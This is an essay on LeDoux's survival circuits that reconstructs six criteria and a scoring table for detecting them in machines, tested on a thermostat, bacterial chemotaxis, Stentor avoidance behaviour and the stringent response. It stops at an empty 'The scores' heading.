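# Survival circuits and the criteria for finding them in machines

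## What LeDoux means by a survival circuit

A survival circuit is a brain system that detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity, such as a predator or a source of food, and organizes the animal's response to it. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, introduced the concept in 2012, after decades of work on how rats learn about danger. He wanted it to replace the looser practice of saying that an animal flees because it is afraid and then looking for the part of the brain that makes fear. On LeDoux's account, the circuit does its detecting and responding without any feeling, and feelings, where they occur, depend on further processes elsewhere in the brain.

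If a survival circuit works without feeling, someone could look for one in a robot, a simulated creature or a language model without first settling whether it is conscious. LeDoux wrote about animals and gave no criteria for machines, so anyone who wants such a test has to derive it from what he says about brains.

### The definition and the five functions

LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, defined survival circuits as "sensory-motor integrative devices that serve specific adaptive purposes". "Sensory-motor" means that the circuit covers everything from detecting a stimulus to controlling the muscles and glands. Each circuit is sensitive to information about one kind of challenge or opportunity. It uses that information to control behaviour and internal adjustments, such as changes in heart rate. These responses help to resolve the situation, for example by getting the animal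 to safety or letting it eat the food.

LeDoux listed circuits for five functions "at a minimum": defence, the maintenance of energy and nutritional supplies, fluid balance, thermoregulation and reproduction. More functions may belong on the list, and those already on it will probably need subdividing. For instance, he thought it unlikely that a single circuit handles all defence.

LeDoux sorts behaviour by what it does for the animal and ignores what a human would feel while doing it. His five circuits therefore match almost nothing in the best-known list of emotions, by the psychologist Paul Ekman, which has fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise. His list has no anger circuit because he thinks aggression is several different things. An animal that attacks to protect itself uses defence circuitry, while two males fighting over a mate belong under reproduction and a predator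 killing its prey belongs under feeding. Happiness is likewise split among the products of circuits for eating, drinking, mating and keeping warm.

Each circuit has its own triggers. An innate trigger activates the circuit without prior learning, because genes specify the relevant connections early in development. For rodents, the innate triggers of defence include predator odours, other rodents' alarm calls, very loud sounds and bright open spaces. Often a simple feature is enough. For example, a rat responds to particular chemicals in a cat's odour without needing to recognize a cat.

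A learned trigger is a stimulus that activates the circuit because it has occurred together with an innate trigger. The response it produces is still innate. A tone that used to accompany food can make a rat eat even when it is full, and a tone that used to accompany an electric shock makes a rat freeze.

### From a tone to a frozen rat

In the example researchers know best, an experimenter plays a tone to a rat and delivers a mild shock to its feet at the same time. Afterward, the tone alone makes the rat freeze. Staying completely still in the wild makes a predator less likely to notice or attack it. The rat's heart rate and blood pressure also change, and stress hormones enter its blood.

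Signals about the tone and the shock both arrive at the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in each side of the brain. Before training, the tone activates the neurons there only weakly. During the pairing, the shock strongly activates the same neurons while the tone is weakly activating them, which strengthens the synapses that carry the tone signal. In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) describes how gene expression and the making of new proteins then turn this temporary change into a lasting memory.

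From then on the tone can activate the lateral nucleus by itself. The lateral nucleus activates the central nucleus of the amygdala, both directly and through neighbouring cell groups. The central nucleus sends fibres to the ventrolateral part of the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region, and that part's outputs to motor areas produce the freezing. Other fibres from the central nucleus change the heart rate, trigger hormone release and raise arousal across the brain. As expected, damage to the ventrolateral part disrupts freezing. Damage to the dorsolateral part makes the rat freeze more, which suggests that the two parts interact.

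After conditioning, the tone makes a rat freeze, whereas the shock itself makes it jump and run. So conditioning has not simply transferred the shock response to a new cue. On LeDoux's reading, it has changed the meaning of the tone, which is now a threat. For the same reason, he prefers to call the procedure "threat conditioning", while most of the field calls it fear conditioning.

Rats respond to the smell of a cat without training, and the signals take a different route. The vomeronasal system, a part of the olfactory apparatus, detects the odour and sends signals to the medial nucleus of the amygdala. From there they go to two parts of the hypothalamus, first the ventromedial hypothalamus and then the premammillary nucleus, and finally to the dorsal part of the periaqueductal gray. The tone route also runs from the amygdala to the periaqueductal gray, but it uses different subdivisions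 of each. In 2012 LeDoux noted that nobody had carefully explored whether it has a hypothalamic link as well. Within the odour route, separate groups of cells deal with predators and with dangerous members of the rat's own species.

The term "the defensive survival circuit" covers several pathways that do similar jobs. In 2012 it was still unclear how the innate and learned pathways fit together, partly because the path through the brain of the shock used in conditioning experiments is difficult to trace. The shock stands in for the tissue damage of a predator's bite.

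### Requirements, behaviours and circuits

Much of this wiring is found across mammals, and birds and reptiles have comparable amygdala circuitry. Flies have no amygdala but still freeze, and researchers have identified the circuits that control this freezing. Even single-celled organisms, which have no neurons, move away from harmful chemicals.

LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, separates three levels. The top level consists of universal survival requirements. Every organism has to manage its energy, regulate its fluids, defend itself against harm and reproduce. The middle level consists of the behaviours a species uses to meet those requirements, which depend on its body plan. Some mammals escape by running, others by flying or swimming. The lowest level consists of survival circuits, the neural circuits that implement those behaviours in each kind of animal.

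The scheme changes what we should expect evolution to have preserved. Organisms have had to defend and feed themselves since life began, but each body plan has brought its own way of moving to meet these needs. It therefore makes no sense to trace a fleeing deer's movements back to a bacterium. LeDoux was at first inclined to think that animals inherited their defensive and feeding behaviours from ancient microbes, but he came to find this claim too strong.

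In 2012 LeDoux described the survival circuits of mammals as largely general across species, with the visible responses varying from one species to the next, but in 2022 he calls the circuits species-specific. The descriptions differ mostly because the first paper compares mammals with one another, while the second goes back to single-celled organisms. Still, "circuit" could mean either a particular piece of inherited anatomy or whatever neural arrangement performs the function in a given animal. In 2012 he had already attributed survival circuits to all complex animals, including invertebrates, while saying that invertebrates lack the circuits that vertebrates share. LeDoux does not say so explicitly, but this implies that shared anatomy cannot be what makes something a survival circuit.

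### Why it is no longer a "fear circuit"

For years LeDoux called the amygdala pathways the fear system, but in 2014 he described this as a mistake. Researchers had used the word "fear" in different senses. Those in the behaviourist tradition, which admitted only observable events into psychology, used it for whatever connects a threat to a defensive response, not for a conscious feeling. LeDoux wrote to several of them to check, and all four who replied confirmed this. Others did mean a conscious feeling, including O. Hobart Mowrer, a leading figure in the early research, who held that consciously experienced fear must be present to cause the behaviour.

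Outsiders could not tell the two uses of "fear" apart and naturally took the word to mean the feeling. The amygdala appeared in novels, songs and self-help books as the brain's "fear centre", and people introduced LeDoux at lectures as the man who had discovered how the feeling arises there. He proposed keeping "fear" for the feeling and calling the pathways that detect threats and control responses to them a "defensive survival circuit".

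LeDoux told the science writer John Horgan (2026), in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, that he had expected colleagues to reject or ignore what he said about consciousness. But the resistance to the new term surprised him, because the field already used "defence" and "fear" interchangeably. He says the term has since come into wider use. The sharpest objection he mentions came from Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington, who warned that his emphasis on subjective experience would take psychiatry back to its dark ages. Their objection is about how much weight feelings deserve in medicine, so one could share it and still accept everything LeDoux says about how a rat comes to freeze.

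### What "nonconscious" claims

Someone who meets a snake on a path freezes and feels afraid. LeDoux thinks the snake triggers both responses and neither has to cause the other, so concluding that the fear caused the freezing mistakes a correlation for a cause. In his model, information about the snake leaves the sensory system by two outputs. One goes to the amygdala and controls behaviour and physiology. The other goes to cortical circuits that help assemble the feeling.

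His account of the feeling is a higher-order theory of consciousness. Such theories hold that a brain state becomes a conscious experience only when the brain represents that state again at a higher level. In LeDoux's version, a person has the experience of seeing an apple only when areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex re-represent the activity in the visual cortex, together with memories that make the thing recognizable as an apple.

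Fear comes about in the same way, but more goes into it: the stimulus and its setting, the activity of the survival circuit, the arousal of the brain, feedback from the body, and memories of similar situations. LeDoux calls the wider mobilization of brain and body a "global organismic state". In *Feelings*, LeDoux (2015) compares this to making soup. Salt, garlic and chicken exist whether or not anyone makes soup, and none of them is a soup ingredient by nature. He argues that fear likewise emerges from ingredients that are not themselves emotional.

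No single ingredient of fear is essential. A person can dread failing in life without a defensive survival circuit triggering the dread. Other survival circuits can also contribute to fear. A climber stranded without food or shelter may be afraid because of bodily signals of hunger and cold. This is why LeDoux says that survival circuits influence feelings indirectly and that their function is not to produce feelings.

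### The evidence, and what it leaves open

Most of the evidence comes from humans, who can say what they feel. When experimenters show people a threatening picture without their being aware of it, their bodies still respond and the amygdala still becomes active. They report no particular feeling, even when told to look for one. People with blindsight, who cannot consciously see because their visual cortex is damaged, also show bodily responses and amygdala activity to visual threats, without any obvious fear.

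Brain damage can impair either threat conditioning or the memory of it while leaving the other intact. People with damage to the hippocampus acquire the conditioned response but do not remember the procedure, while people with damage to the amygdala remember the procedure but do not acquire the response.

A more direct test is to activate the amygdala. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (2026) describes a study in which Inman and colleagues electrically stimulated the amygdala in human participants. In eight of them, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance changed as they do in emotion, but only one of the eight reported fear.

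In all these findings, a circuit is active while the person reports no feeling. There is also evidence that people can feel fear without the amygdala. In 2014 LeDoux discussed a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides who could still feel afraid. The result made headlines, but he thought it should have surprised only those who believed that the amygdala makes fear. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* cites a patient, S.M., who has no amygdala and behaves fearlessly in many situations, yet can experience panic.

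Subliminal conditioning is sometimes weaker than ordinary conditioning, which LeDoux attributes to the degraded stimulus. The patients without an amygdala show that fear does not require that structure, but it may still require another subcortical defence circuit. LeDoux says the periaqueductal gray also helps detect signals from inside the body that trigger defensive behaviour, and it could have been involved in S.M.'s panic.

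A harder problem is that nearly all of the human evidence rests on the assumption that people who report no feeling have none. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that subcortical circuits produce raw feelings before any cortical interpretation. None of these experiments would detect a faint feeling of that sort if the person could not put it into words. LeDoux regards verbal report as the best measure available but concedes that it does not always match experience. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) states that both sides accept that subcortical circuits drive behaviour but disagree about whether the activity is felt. It adds that no experiment can demonstrate Panksepp's claim, since only the correlates of a feeling can be measured.

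LeDoux explains the freezing by tracing a path from the tone to the strengthened synapses, and from there to the periaqueductal gray. No step in this explanation requires a feeling, so it works even if Panksepp is right that the animal feels something along the way. This is the part of LeDoux's view that matters most for the definition.

"I do not deny consciousness in other animals," LeDoux wrote in 2022, and he was comfortable saying that some of them probably have conscious experiences. His point is about what can count as evidence. People can describe what they are conscious of, but they can respond only nonverbally to things they are not conscious of. An animal's responses are nonverbal in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't in itself show whether it is conscious of what it is responding to.

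LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, allows that rats may well have some form of "rat fear", but the freezing and the racing heart would accompany that fear, not result from it. All mammals share certain areas in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. LeDoux speculates that if research on humans ties those areas to a tacit, wordless kind of awareness, all mammals might be capable of it.

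## Turning the definition into a list of criteria

According to LeDoux, rats and flies both have survival circuits, although their nervous systems are very different. Before asking whether a machine could have one, we need to know what makes both the rat's circuit and the fly's survival circuits.

### Descent, mechanism or function

Biologists group by descent when they treat a bat's wing and a human arm as versions of the same structure, because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Grouping by mechanism puts together things whose parts work in the same way, whatever their ancestry. The members of a functional kind do the same thing. Clocks are a functional kind because a sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, even though they have no parts in common.

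In 2012 LeDoux drew on descent, shared mechanism and function to relate survival circuits across species. For mammals he relied on descent, following the same amygdala nuclei from rats to rabbits, monkeys and humans. For insects he considered a shared mechanism. Flies and rodents process odours in structures that have no common origin but are organized on similar principles, and he suggested that survival circuits might also share principles at the level of small groups of neurons. But he proposed defining the circuits by what they evolved to do, since the same core circuit can make one mammal run and another swim. He wrote that this approach yields "a species-independent set of criteria".

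The choice determines which machines can qualify. No robot descends from an animal, so grouping by descent excludes every machine before any testing. Grouping by mechanism admits only machines whose organization resembles that of some animal's circuit. Grouping by function admits anything that performs the same function. LeDoux's remark favours function, but he was talking about "brain systems" in different species, and he doesn't extend it to things without brains.

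Philosophers use the term multiple realization for physically different things performing the same function. Jerry Fodor made the idea prominent in 1974 with the example of money. Economists can state laws about monetary exchange even though payments by coin and by cheque have nothing physical in common. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) similarly argues that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. The article allows that metabolism and other bodily processes might matter for consciousness in a way no simulation captures. That possibility matters less here, because LeDoux defines survival circuits without reference to consciousness.

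A functional kind can also be defined so loosely that we learn nothing from it. Lawrence Shapiro's example is the corkscrew. One model pulls the cork with a single lever and another with a pair of wings, and there seems to be nothing to discover about corkscrews in general except that they remove corks. Shapiro and Thomas Polger have argued that multiple realization is much rarer than Fodor's followers assumed. Daniel Weiskopf disagrees. He points to early vision, where different physical mechanisms in different species converge on the same functional properties, and he thinks functional kinds are justified by their role in successful scientific models.

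Saying that defence circuits respond to danger tells us little, because that is how they are defined. A useful list of criteria needs some entries that don't follow from the others and that a given system could fail to meet. LeDoux supplies such entries when he says that an active survival circuit also suppresses unrelated behaviour and makes other useful actions more likely. Neither effect follows from detecting and countering a threat. Animals have an obvious reason to work this way, since a body can't flee and eat at once. A program that runs many processes in parallel may have no such reason, and might defend itself while its other processes carry on as before.

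### Six criteria

The list below, including its division into necessary and typical criteria, is a reconstruction and does not appear in LeDoux's work.

1. A survival function. The component serves a requirement that the system must meet to stay in existence or reproduce. LeDoux identifies circuits by their evolved function, such as defence or thermoregulation. This criterion is necessary, because without it any sensor wired to a motor would qualify. How something that did not evolve can have a function at all is a separate problem.

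2. Function-specific triggers. LeDoux calls the mechanism that computes "circuit-specific stimulus information" a key component. A defence circuit has to react to predators and other sources of harm, and potential mates or food must not set it off. Selective detection is therefore necessary. At least one innate trigger is necessary as well, whatever "innate" may mean in a machine, because learned triggers get their power from innate ones and the chain has to start somewhere. Learning new triggers is typical and comes in degrees. Even animals do not learn every pairing equally well: they connect a taste with nausea more readily than with a shock.

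3. Elicited responses suited to the trigger. On detecting a trigger, the circuit initiates hard-wired responses that are "appropriate to the computed evaluation". This is necessary, but only as a disposition. A hungry animal that hears a signal for food cannot eat until it finds some, and LeDoux says that the main effect in such cases is to mobilize resources for getting there. Freezing itself occurs mainly in confined spaces that offer no escape. So an experimenter who sees no response may simply have chosen the wrong setting.

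4. Global mobilization. LeDoux describes a state in which the resources of the brain are "coordinated and monopolized" for dealing with the situation. A threatened animal stops feeding, drinking and mating, and attends to whatever bears on the threat. The resulting arousal also feeds back to the circuit that caused it, which helps the threat to go on driving the circuit. This criterion is typical and graded. For instance, a threat normally suppresses feeding, but at some point the risk of starvation outweighs the risk of attack.

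5. Action readiness. This is a raised tendency to perform any of several actions that serve the same end. The term is not LeDoux's, but he says that learned responses relevant to the survival function become "potentiated". If a hungry animal has learned to press a bar for food, a signal for food makes it press more. A signal for water has a smaller effect, and a signal for shock makes it press less. The shock signal does, however, strengthen responses that the animal has learned in order to avoid harm. Bar-pressing is no part of a rat's inheritance, so these effects go beyond the built-in responses of the previous criterion. Readiness is also typical and graded.

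6. An identifiable circuit. In 2022 LeDoux described survival circuits as the neural implementation of survival behaviours. For a machine, the equivalent is some organization that connects the detecting to the responding, such that interfering with it changes the response, as damage to the periaqueductal gray changes a rat's freezing. The criterion is necessary in this weak form, which does not yet say whether the organization must sit in one place.

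Global mobilization should probably not be added to the necessary criteria, though one could argue for it. LeDoux says that survival circuits help organisms by organizing brain functions, then immediately describes responses rising in priority while other activities are inhibited, which reads like a description of survival circuits in general. But he also presents the global state as a consequence of activating a circuit, and he is much less sure how widespread it is. He attributes survival circuits to invertebrates without hedging, but says of global states in these animals only that the suggestion "would not be too far fetched". He could hardly be so confident about the circuits if they had to produce such states to count. He also calls the exact nature of the states poorly understood, which makes them a poor basis for a definition.

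A component that meets the four necessary criteria but shows no mobilization or readiness would still be a survival circuit, though a minimal one that has little in common with the rat's.

The list does not require a circuit to operate without consciousness, although LeDoux holds that threat circuits "operate nonconsciously". He means that the circuits can function without feeling, though the animal may still feel something. Requiring the absence of feeling would therefore go beyond his claim, and we would have to settle whether a machine is conscious before we could apply the test.

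### Scarantino: basic emotions by another name?

A built-in program for dealing with a recurring danger is a lot like a basic emotion in Ekman's theory. He held that each basic emotion is an "affect program" that evolution selected to solve a particular problem. Learning can change what triggers the program, but once triggered, it produces a largely fixed pattern of facial expressions, bodily changes and actions. If that is right, each basic emotion should have its own bodily signature, but decades of research have not found reliable ones.

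The philosopher Scarantino (2018), in *Are LeDoux’s survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, keeps the affect programs but drops the fixed cascade. He proposes that a program such as "basic fear" produces an impulse to act that takes priority over other activities, while learning and circumstances shape the action itself. Basic fear in this sense does not have to be felt. It is hard to distinguish from an active defensive survival circuit. Both LeDoux and Scarantino describe a subcortical mechanism that puts the whole animal into a state of readiness, and a more general cognitive system that adapts behaviour to the circumstances.

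The obvious objection to LeDoux is that he has merely renamed the basic emotions. Scarantino largely agrees, but he thinks it would be "too hasty" to say that some survival circuits are nothing more than basic emotions. He thinks he and LeDoux mainly disagree about what a theory of emotion should explain. LeDoux wants it to explain how feelings arise, and Scarantino wants it to explain how emotions motivate behaviour. People use emotion words both ways. Someone who says that a man shot a bear because he was afraid, for example, is citing a motive. But Scarantino doesn't think everyday usage should settle the matter, just as public confusion shouldn't have stopped astronomers from reclassifying Pluto.

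Calling a machine's component "basic fear" instead of a "defensive survival circuit" does not change whether it meets the criteria.

Scarantino's argument does affect the criteria, however. He points out that dangers vary too much for a fixed set of responses to work well, except in emergencies that demand an instant reaction, such as an object suddenly looming. This loosens the criterion of elicited responses, since the trigger may produce a prioritized impulse that the system can carry out in different ways. Action readiness becomes more important for the same reason, and it would be essential on Scarantino's account of basic emotions.

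Scarantino would also change the logic of the list. Following the philosopher Richard Boyd, he treats basic emotions as a "homeostatic property cluster" kind. Members of such a kind share enough of a set of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying causes, but no single property is necessary. Biological species are the standard example. On this model, a component could fail any one of the six criteria and still be a survival circuit.

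That may well be the better approach for animals, but it seems too permissive for machines. Suppose a server drops all its other jobs and tries one method after another to get a customer's payment through before a deadline. It has a trigger, suitable responses, mobilization, readiness and an identifiable mechanism, but the payment has nothing to do with its own survival. More generally, the properties of a cluster belong together only if something causes them to occur together. In animals, that cause is a shared evolutionary history, but engineers can build any one of the six properties without the others. Until someone shows that the properties also cluster in machines, it is safer to keep the four necessary criteria.

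### Barrett and Finlay: behaviours assembled as needed

The larval zebrafish has one of the simplest nervous systems of any vertebrate. When something looms toward it, a pair of large brainstem cells called Mauthner neurons, which look like a dedicated defence circuit, can flip it away in under 24 milliseconds. If the fish has another 50 milliseconds, these neurons gradually stop contributing to the computation and the escape becomes harder to predict. With up to 200 milliseconds, the fish can take hiding places into account, and the computation extends throughout its brain. A fish that always fled the same way would be easy prey, because predators learn to anticipate what their victims do.

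Barrett and Finlay (2018), in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors*, use this example to question whether any defensive behaviour has its own pre-programmed circuit. They call their proposals "friendly amendments", but the changes are substantial. They suspect that laboratory conditions make defensive behaviour look stereotyped. A rat alone in a featureless box has nowhere to hide and no companions to warn it, and it cannot dodge the shocks as it might dodge a predator.

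Their other evidence comes from research on how brains control movement. An animal running from one point to another could take many trajectories. Each trajectory allows many combinations of joint movements, and each joint movement allows many patterns of muscle activity. The best choice depends on the slope, the surface and how tired the muscles are. No stored program could cover all these cases, so the brain assembles each movement from populations of neurons that stretch from the cortex to the spinal cord. Barrett and Finlay infer that survival behaviours are assembled in the same way, and that structurally different assemblies can produce the same action. Biologists call this degeneracy, and it amounts to multiple realization inside a single animal.

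The objection has several limits. Its conclusion depends on defensive actions being like other purposeful movements. Barrett and Finlay also concede that central intentions may not entirely govern the most basic reflexes, such as startle. Much of their evidence is about how an animal executes a movement once it has a goal, so a more specialized system could still detect the threat and set the goal. The effects of small midbrain lesions on a rat's freezing would also be surprising if no part of the brain had a special role in defence. The zebrafish evidence is harder to reconcile with such a system, because the decision itself seems to spread through the brain when time allows.

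LeDoux also allows for more flexibility than the word "circuit" suggests. In 2012 he wrote that innate responses are not completely inflexible and can vary in timing and intensity.

The criterion of an identifiable circuit changes the most. It should require an organization that researchers can pick out by its effects from one occasion to the next, even if the system recruits different components each time. It can't require a fixed part used only for defence. The criterion of elicited responses loosens again, in the same direction as under Scarantino's argument. The response must always suit the threat, but the movements may vary.

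Degeneracy also complicates the tests. If an engineer disables a component and the defensive behaviour continues, the component may have had no part in it, or another assembly may have taken over. So a negative result from a single intervention is weak evidence.

### What LeDoux has said about machines

LeDoux's papers on survival circuits apply the concept only to organisms. He comes closest to discussing machines in his 2023 book *The Four Realms of Existence*. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight The Four Realms of Existence* (2025), he summarizes its thesis that a human being is a composite of biological, neurobiological, cognitive and conscious realms, all of which are "deep down, biological". His NYU page cites a discussion of the book in *Nature* under a headline about whether machines can have consciousness.

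LeDoux's published account of survival circuits leaves open whether a robot could have them. His phrase "deep down, biological" is about what human beings are made of. One can accept it and still think that something non-biological could perform the function of one of our circuits.

*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) offers a precedent for such a checklist for machines, though for a different target. It specifies eight components that a machine needs before its control system counts as "emotion-like". Unmet needs generate drives, and memories of similar situations add a bias toward certain policies. Together these select a general policy, such as "flee", which the system translates into a concrete action, such as moving away from the threat. The system then evaluates the outcome and stores the episode. Borotschnig explicitly says the definition should exclude mere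 mimicry, such as a program with a variable named "fear".

The six criteria need the same protection, so they depend on what a component does, whatever its designers call it. They don't require memory of past episodes, which Borotschnig makes compulsory, because a survival circuit could run on innate triggers alone. But they do require the circuit to serve one of the system's own needs, whereas an emotion-like controller could serve any need its designer specifies.

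### The scoring table

Each criterion gets one of four scores: met, partly met, not met or untested. "Not met" requires a test that could have revealed the property but didn't. If nobody has run such a test, the score is "untested", however unlikely the property seems. A designer's description of a system can suggest what to test, but does not count as a result. A score of "not met" on a necessary criterion rules a component out, while a low score on a typical criterion only makes it less like the mammalian case.

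| Criterion | Status | Met if | Partly met if | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival function | Necessary | The component helps the system itself to continue or reproduce | It does so only in some conditions | |
| Function-specific triggers | Necessary, except for learning | It responds selectively to at least one innate trigger and can learn others | It responds selectively to an innate trigger but cannot learn others | |
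| Elicited responses | Necessary | The trigger produces a response that helps to resolve the situation | The response helps with only some of the triggers | |
| Global mobilization | Typical, graded | Unrelated activities give way and resources shift across the system | Only a few other processes change | |
| Action readiness | Typical, graded | Several different actions with the same purpose become more likely | Only closely similar actions become more likely | |
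| Identifiable circuit | Necessary | Interventions on some organization change the response selectively | Interventions change the response but also much else | |

A household thermostat is a useful first case because thermoregulation is on LeDoux's list. It switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough.

The thermostat does well on detection and response but still fails, because the temperature it controls matters to the people in the house, not to the thermostat. An overheated mammal protects itself by sweating or panting, and it can also drink or look for shade. Adding learning to the thermostat would not help. If a more elaborate model learned to start the heating whenever a sensor reported an open window, because the temperature had usually dropped afterward, it would fully meet the criterion for triggers, but its score for survival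 function would not change.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Survival function | Not met | The device goes on working in a cold room |
| Function-specific triggers | Partly met | It has a built-in temperature threshold but cannot learn new triggers |
| Elicited responses | Met | The heating warms the room, and this ends the response |
| Global mobilization | Not met | It has no other activities to suppress |
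| Action readiness | Not met | It has only one action |
| Identifiable circuit | Met | Disconnecting the sensor from the switch abolishes the response |

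## Single-celled organisms as a test of the criteria

The thermostat fails the criteria because a cold room does it no harm. A bacterium, by contrast, can die of starvation or poison, but it has no neurons. If single cells meet the criteria, a nervous system is only one way to build a survival circuit.

### How a bacterium steers

The University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* lists sugars and certain amino acids among the chemicals that *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims toward. The bacterium swims away from alcohols and fatty acids. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis.

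The cell swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run. When they turn clockwise, they fly apart (*Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*), and the cell tumbles roughly in place. The next run starts in a roughly random direction. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) gives averages of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 second for a tumble. Berg and Douglas Brown had tracked single cells in three dimensions in 1972. One of their tracks, reproduced in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility*, shows 26 runs in 29.5 seconds. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports similar times for 2,551 cells of the same strain, 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles.

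The cell cannot choose a direction, but it can delay its next tumble when its surroundings are improving, so runs toward food last longer than runs away from it. In a simulation Berg describes, this makes the cell drift up the gradient at about 8 percent of its swimming speed.

To do this, the cell has to detect whether a concentration is rising. In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated that in a gradient bacteria can follow, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell may differ by only one part in 10,000. Random fluctuations in the number of nearby molecules would swamp that difference, so Macnab and Koshland suspected that the cell compares concentrations over time instead. To test this, they exposed *Salmonella* bacteria to a change in the concentration of serine, an amino acid that attracts them, within about 0.2 seconds. They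 then watched the cells in the new solution, which had no gradient.

The cells still responded. After a drop from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and took 12 seconds to return to normal. After a rise, they swam unusually smoothly, sometimes for as long as 5 minutes. Mixing without a change in concentration had no effect. Two observers who did not know which change the cells had undergone identified it correctly in all 15 cases.

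Later work has traced the response from the cell surface to the flagella:

1. Receptors in the cell membrane bind particular chemicals. One type responds to serine and also to the repellent leucine, and another to the attractant aspartate and the repellent nickel.
2. The receptors control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. Attractants make CheA less active and repellents make it more active.
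3. CheY carrying a phosphate group diffuses to the motors of the flagella and makes clockwise rotation, and so a tumble, more likely. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate, which ends the signal. In mutants without a working CheZ the whole response takes about ten times as long.
4. Two further enzymes adjust the receptors. CheR adds methyl groups, which make a receptor activate CheA more strongly, and CheB removes them. When an attractant has quieted CheA, methyl groups build up until CheA is back at its usual level.

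The last step takes a few seconds, so the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few moments earlier and serve as a short memory. Berg reports that a brief pulse of attractant makes runs more likely for about 1 second and then less likely for about 3. In effect, the cell subtracts the earlier concentration from the present one. The second phase is absent in mutants that lack CheR and CheB.

The triggers are innate and quite specific. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that mutants unable to digest galactose still swim toward it, and that normal cells do not swim toward glycerol, though they can live on it. Lecuit also reproduces this work. So the receptors detect certain chemicals whether or not the cell benefits from them. A rat responds to cat odour in much the same way.

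Chemotaxis is less convincing as a defence system. A loss of serine and a rise in a repellent have the same effect on CheY, so the signal that reaches the motor doesn't distinguish danger from disappearing food. Berg adds that cells ignore repellents that increase slowly enough. He calls *E. coli* an "optimist" because it prolongs good runs and doesn't cut bad ones short. Macnab and Koshland thought "avoidance response" was a misleading term for tumbling because the new direction is random. LeDoux cited their paper in 2012 for the claim that bacteria retract from harmful chemicals, but they had tested only attractants. Other evidence, such as experiments with the repellent benzoate, does support the claim. Still, chemotaxis is better described as a single system for reaching better surroundings than as separate feeding and defence circuits.

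### Four ways to avoid an irritant

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell, large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to pond debris and beats tiny hairs called cilia to draw food toward its mouth. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he repeatedly applied carmine powder to one, it bent away, altered the beating of its cilia, contracted, and finally let go and swam off. In 1967 two researchers who couldn't obtain this species tried to reproduce his result with a relative that prefers to swim about, and it left as soon as they disturbed it. Jennings's account fell into disrepute after their attempt failed.

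In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) returned to *S. roeseli*. Carmine rarely worked for them, so they used plastic beads about 2 micrometres across, suspended in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. They released the beads in pulses from a fine glass needle near the cell's mouth and filmed the result. When a cell seemed to have returned to rest, they could give it another pulse.

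Few cells went through all four responses in Jennings's order, so the evidence for a hierarchy is statistical. Bending and changes in the cilia often happened together, so the analysis counts them as one mild response. Forty-four cells showed both a mild response and a contraction, and in 40 of them the mild response came first. If both orders were equally likely, the expected number would be 22, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so 40 is 5.4 standard deviations above it.

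Forty-four cells, some of them also in the previous group, eventually detached. All 44 had contracted first, and 30 had also shown a mild response. The comparison with chance is weaker here because it assumes that, without a hierarchy, a given behaviour would precede detachment in half the cells. A behaviour that is simply common would precede detachment more often than that.

Jennings's order therefore seems to be real, but its cause is less clear. Dexter and colleagues describe it as a form of decision-making, in which the cell "changes its mind" about a stimulus that stays much the same. They also admit that azide may have accumulated over several pulses, in which case the cell may have responded more strongly because the stimulus had become stronger. Other single cells show such graded responses. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* describes how *Paramecium*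 turns gently after a weak stimulus and swims backward for longer after stronger ones.

Most strikingly, among the cells that detached, this last step looked like a fair coin toss after each contraction, regardless of what had happened before. If a cell detaches with the same probability *p* after every contraction, the proportion of cells still attached after *k* contractions is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the data for these cells fit this curve well with *p* = 0.50. The published list of behaviours also includes cells that stayed attached, one of which contracted 20 times after a single pulse. When their contractions are counted too, detachment followed only about one contraction in four, so the estimate of *p* depends partly on which cells are included.

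### Starvation as a global state

Neither case shows much of the mobilization that LeDoux describes in mammals. The best candidate for it in bacteria involves no movement at all.

When *E. coli* runs short of an amino acid, the transfer RNAs that should carry it to the ribosomes, where proteins are made, arrive empty. An enzyme called RelA detects the empty carriers at the stalled ribosomes and starts making a small signalling molecule, ppGpp. This molecule spreads through the cell and binds to the enzyme that transcribes genes, changing the activity of hundreds of genes within minutes. The cell sharply reduces its production of new ribosomes, which uses more resources than any other part of growth, and makes more of the enzymes that synthesize amino acids. DNA replication also slows. A second enzyme, SpoT, makes ppGpp during other shortages, such as a lack of carbon, and breaks it down when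 conditions improve. Biologists call this the stringent response.

Mutants show that the response is more than a side effect of running out of material. A starving cell without RelA can hardly make protein either, because it lacks the amino acid, but it keeps making RNA for ribosomes it can't use. Cells that lack both enzymes make no ppGpp and can't grow unless they are given amino acids that normal cells make for themselves.

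The same distinction will matter for machines. A robot that slows down because its battery is nearly empty has been affected by the shortage. If its controller reads the voltage and cancels other tasks to save power, the robot is responding to the shortage. With the voltage sensor disabled, the robot would still slow down, but its controller would no longer cancel tasks to save power.

### The scores

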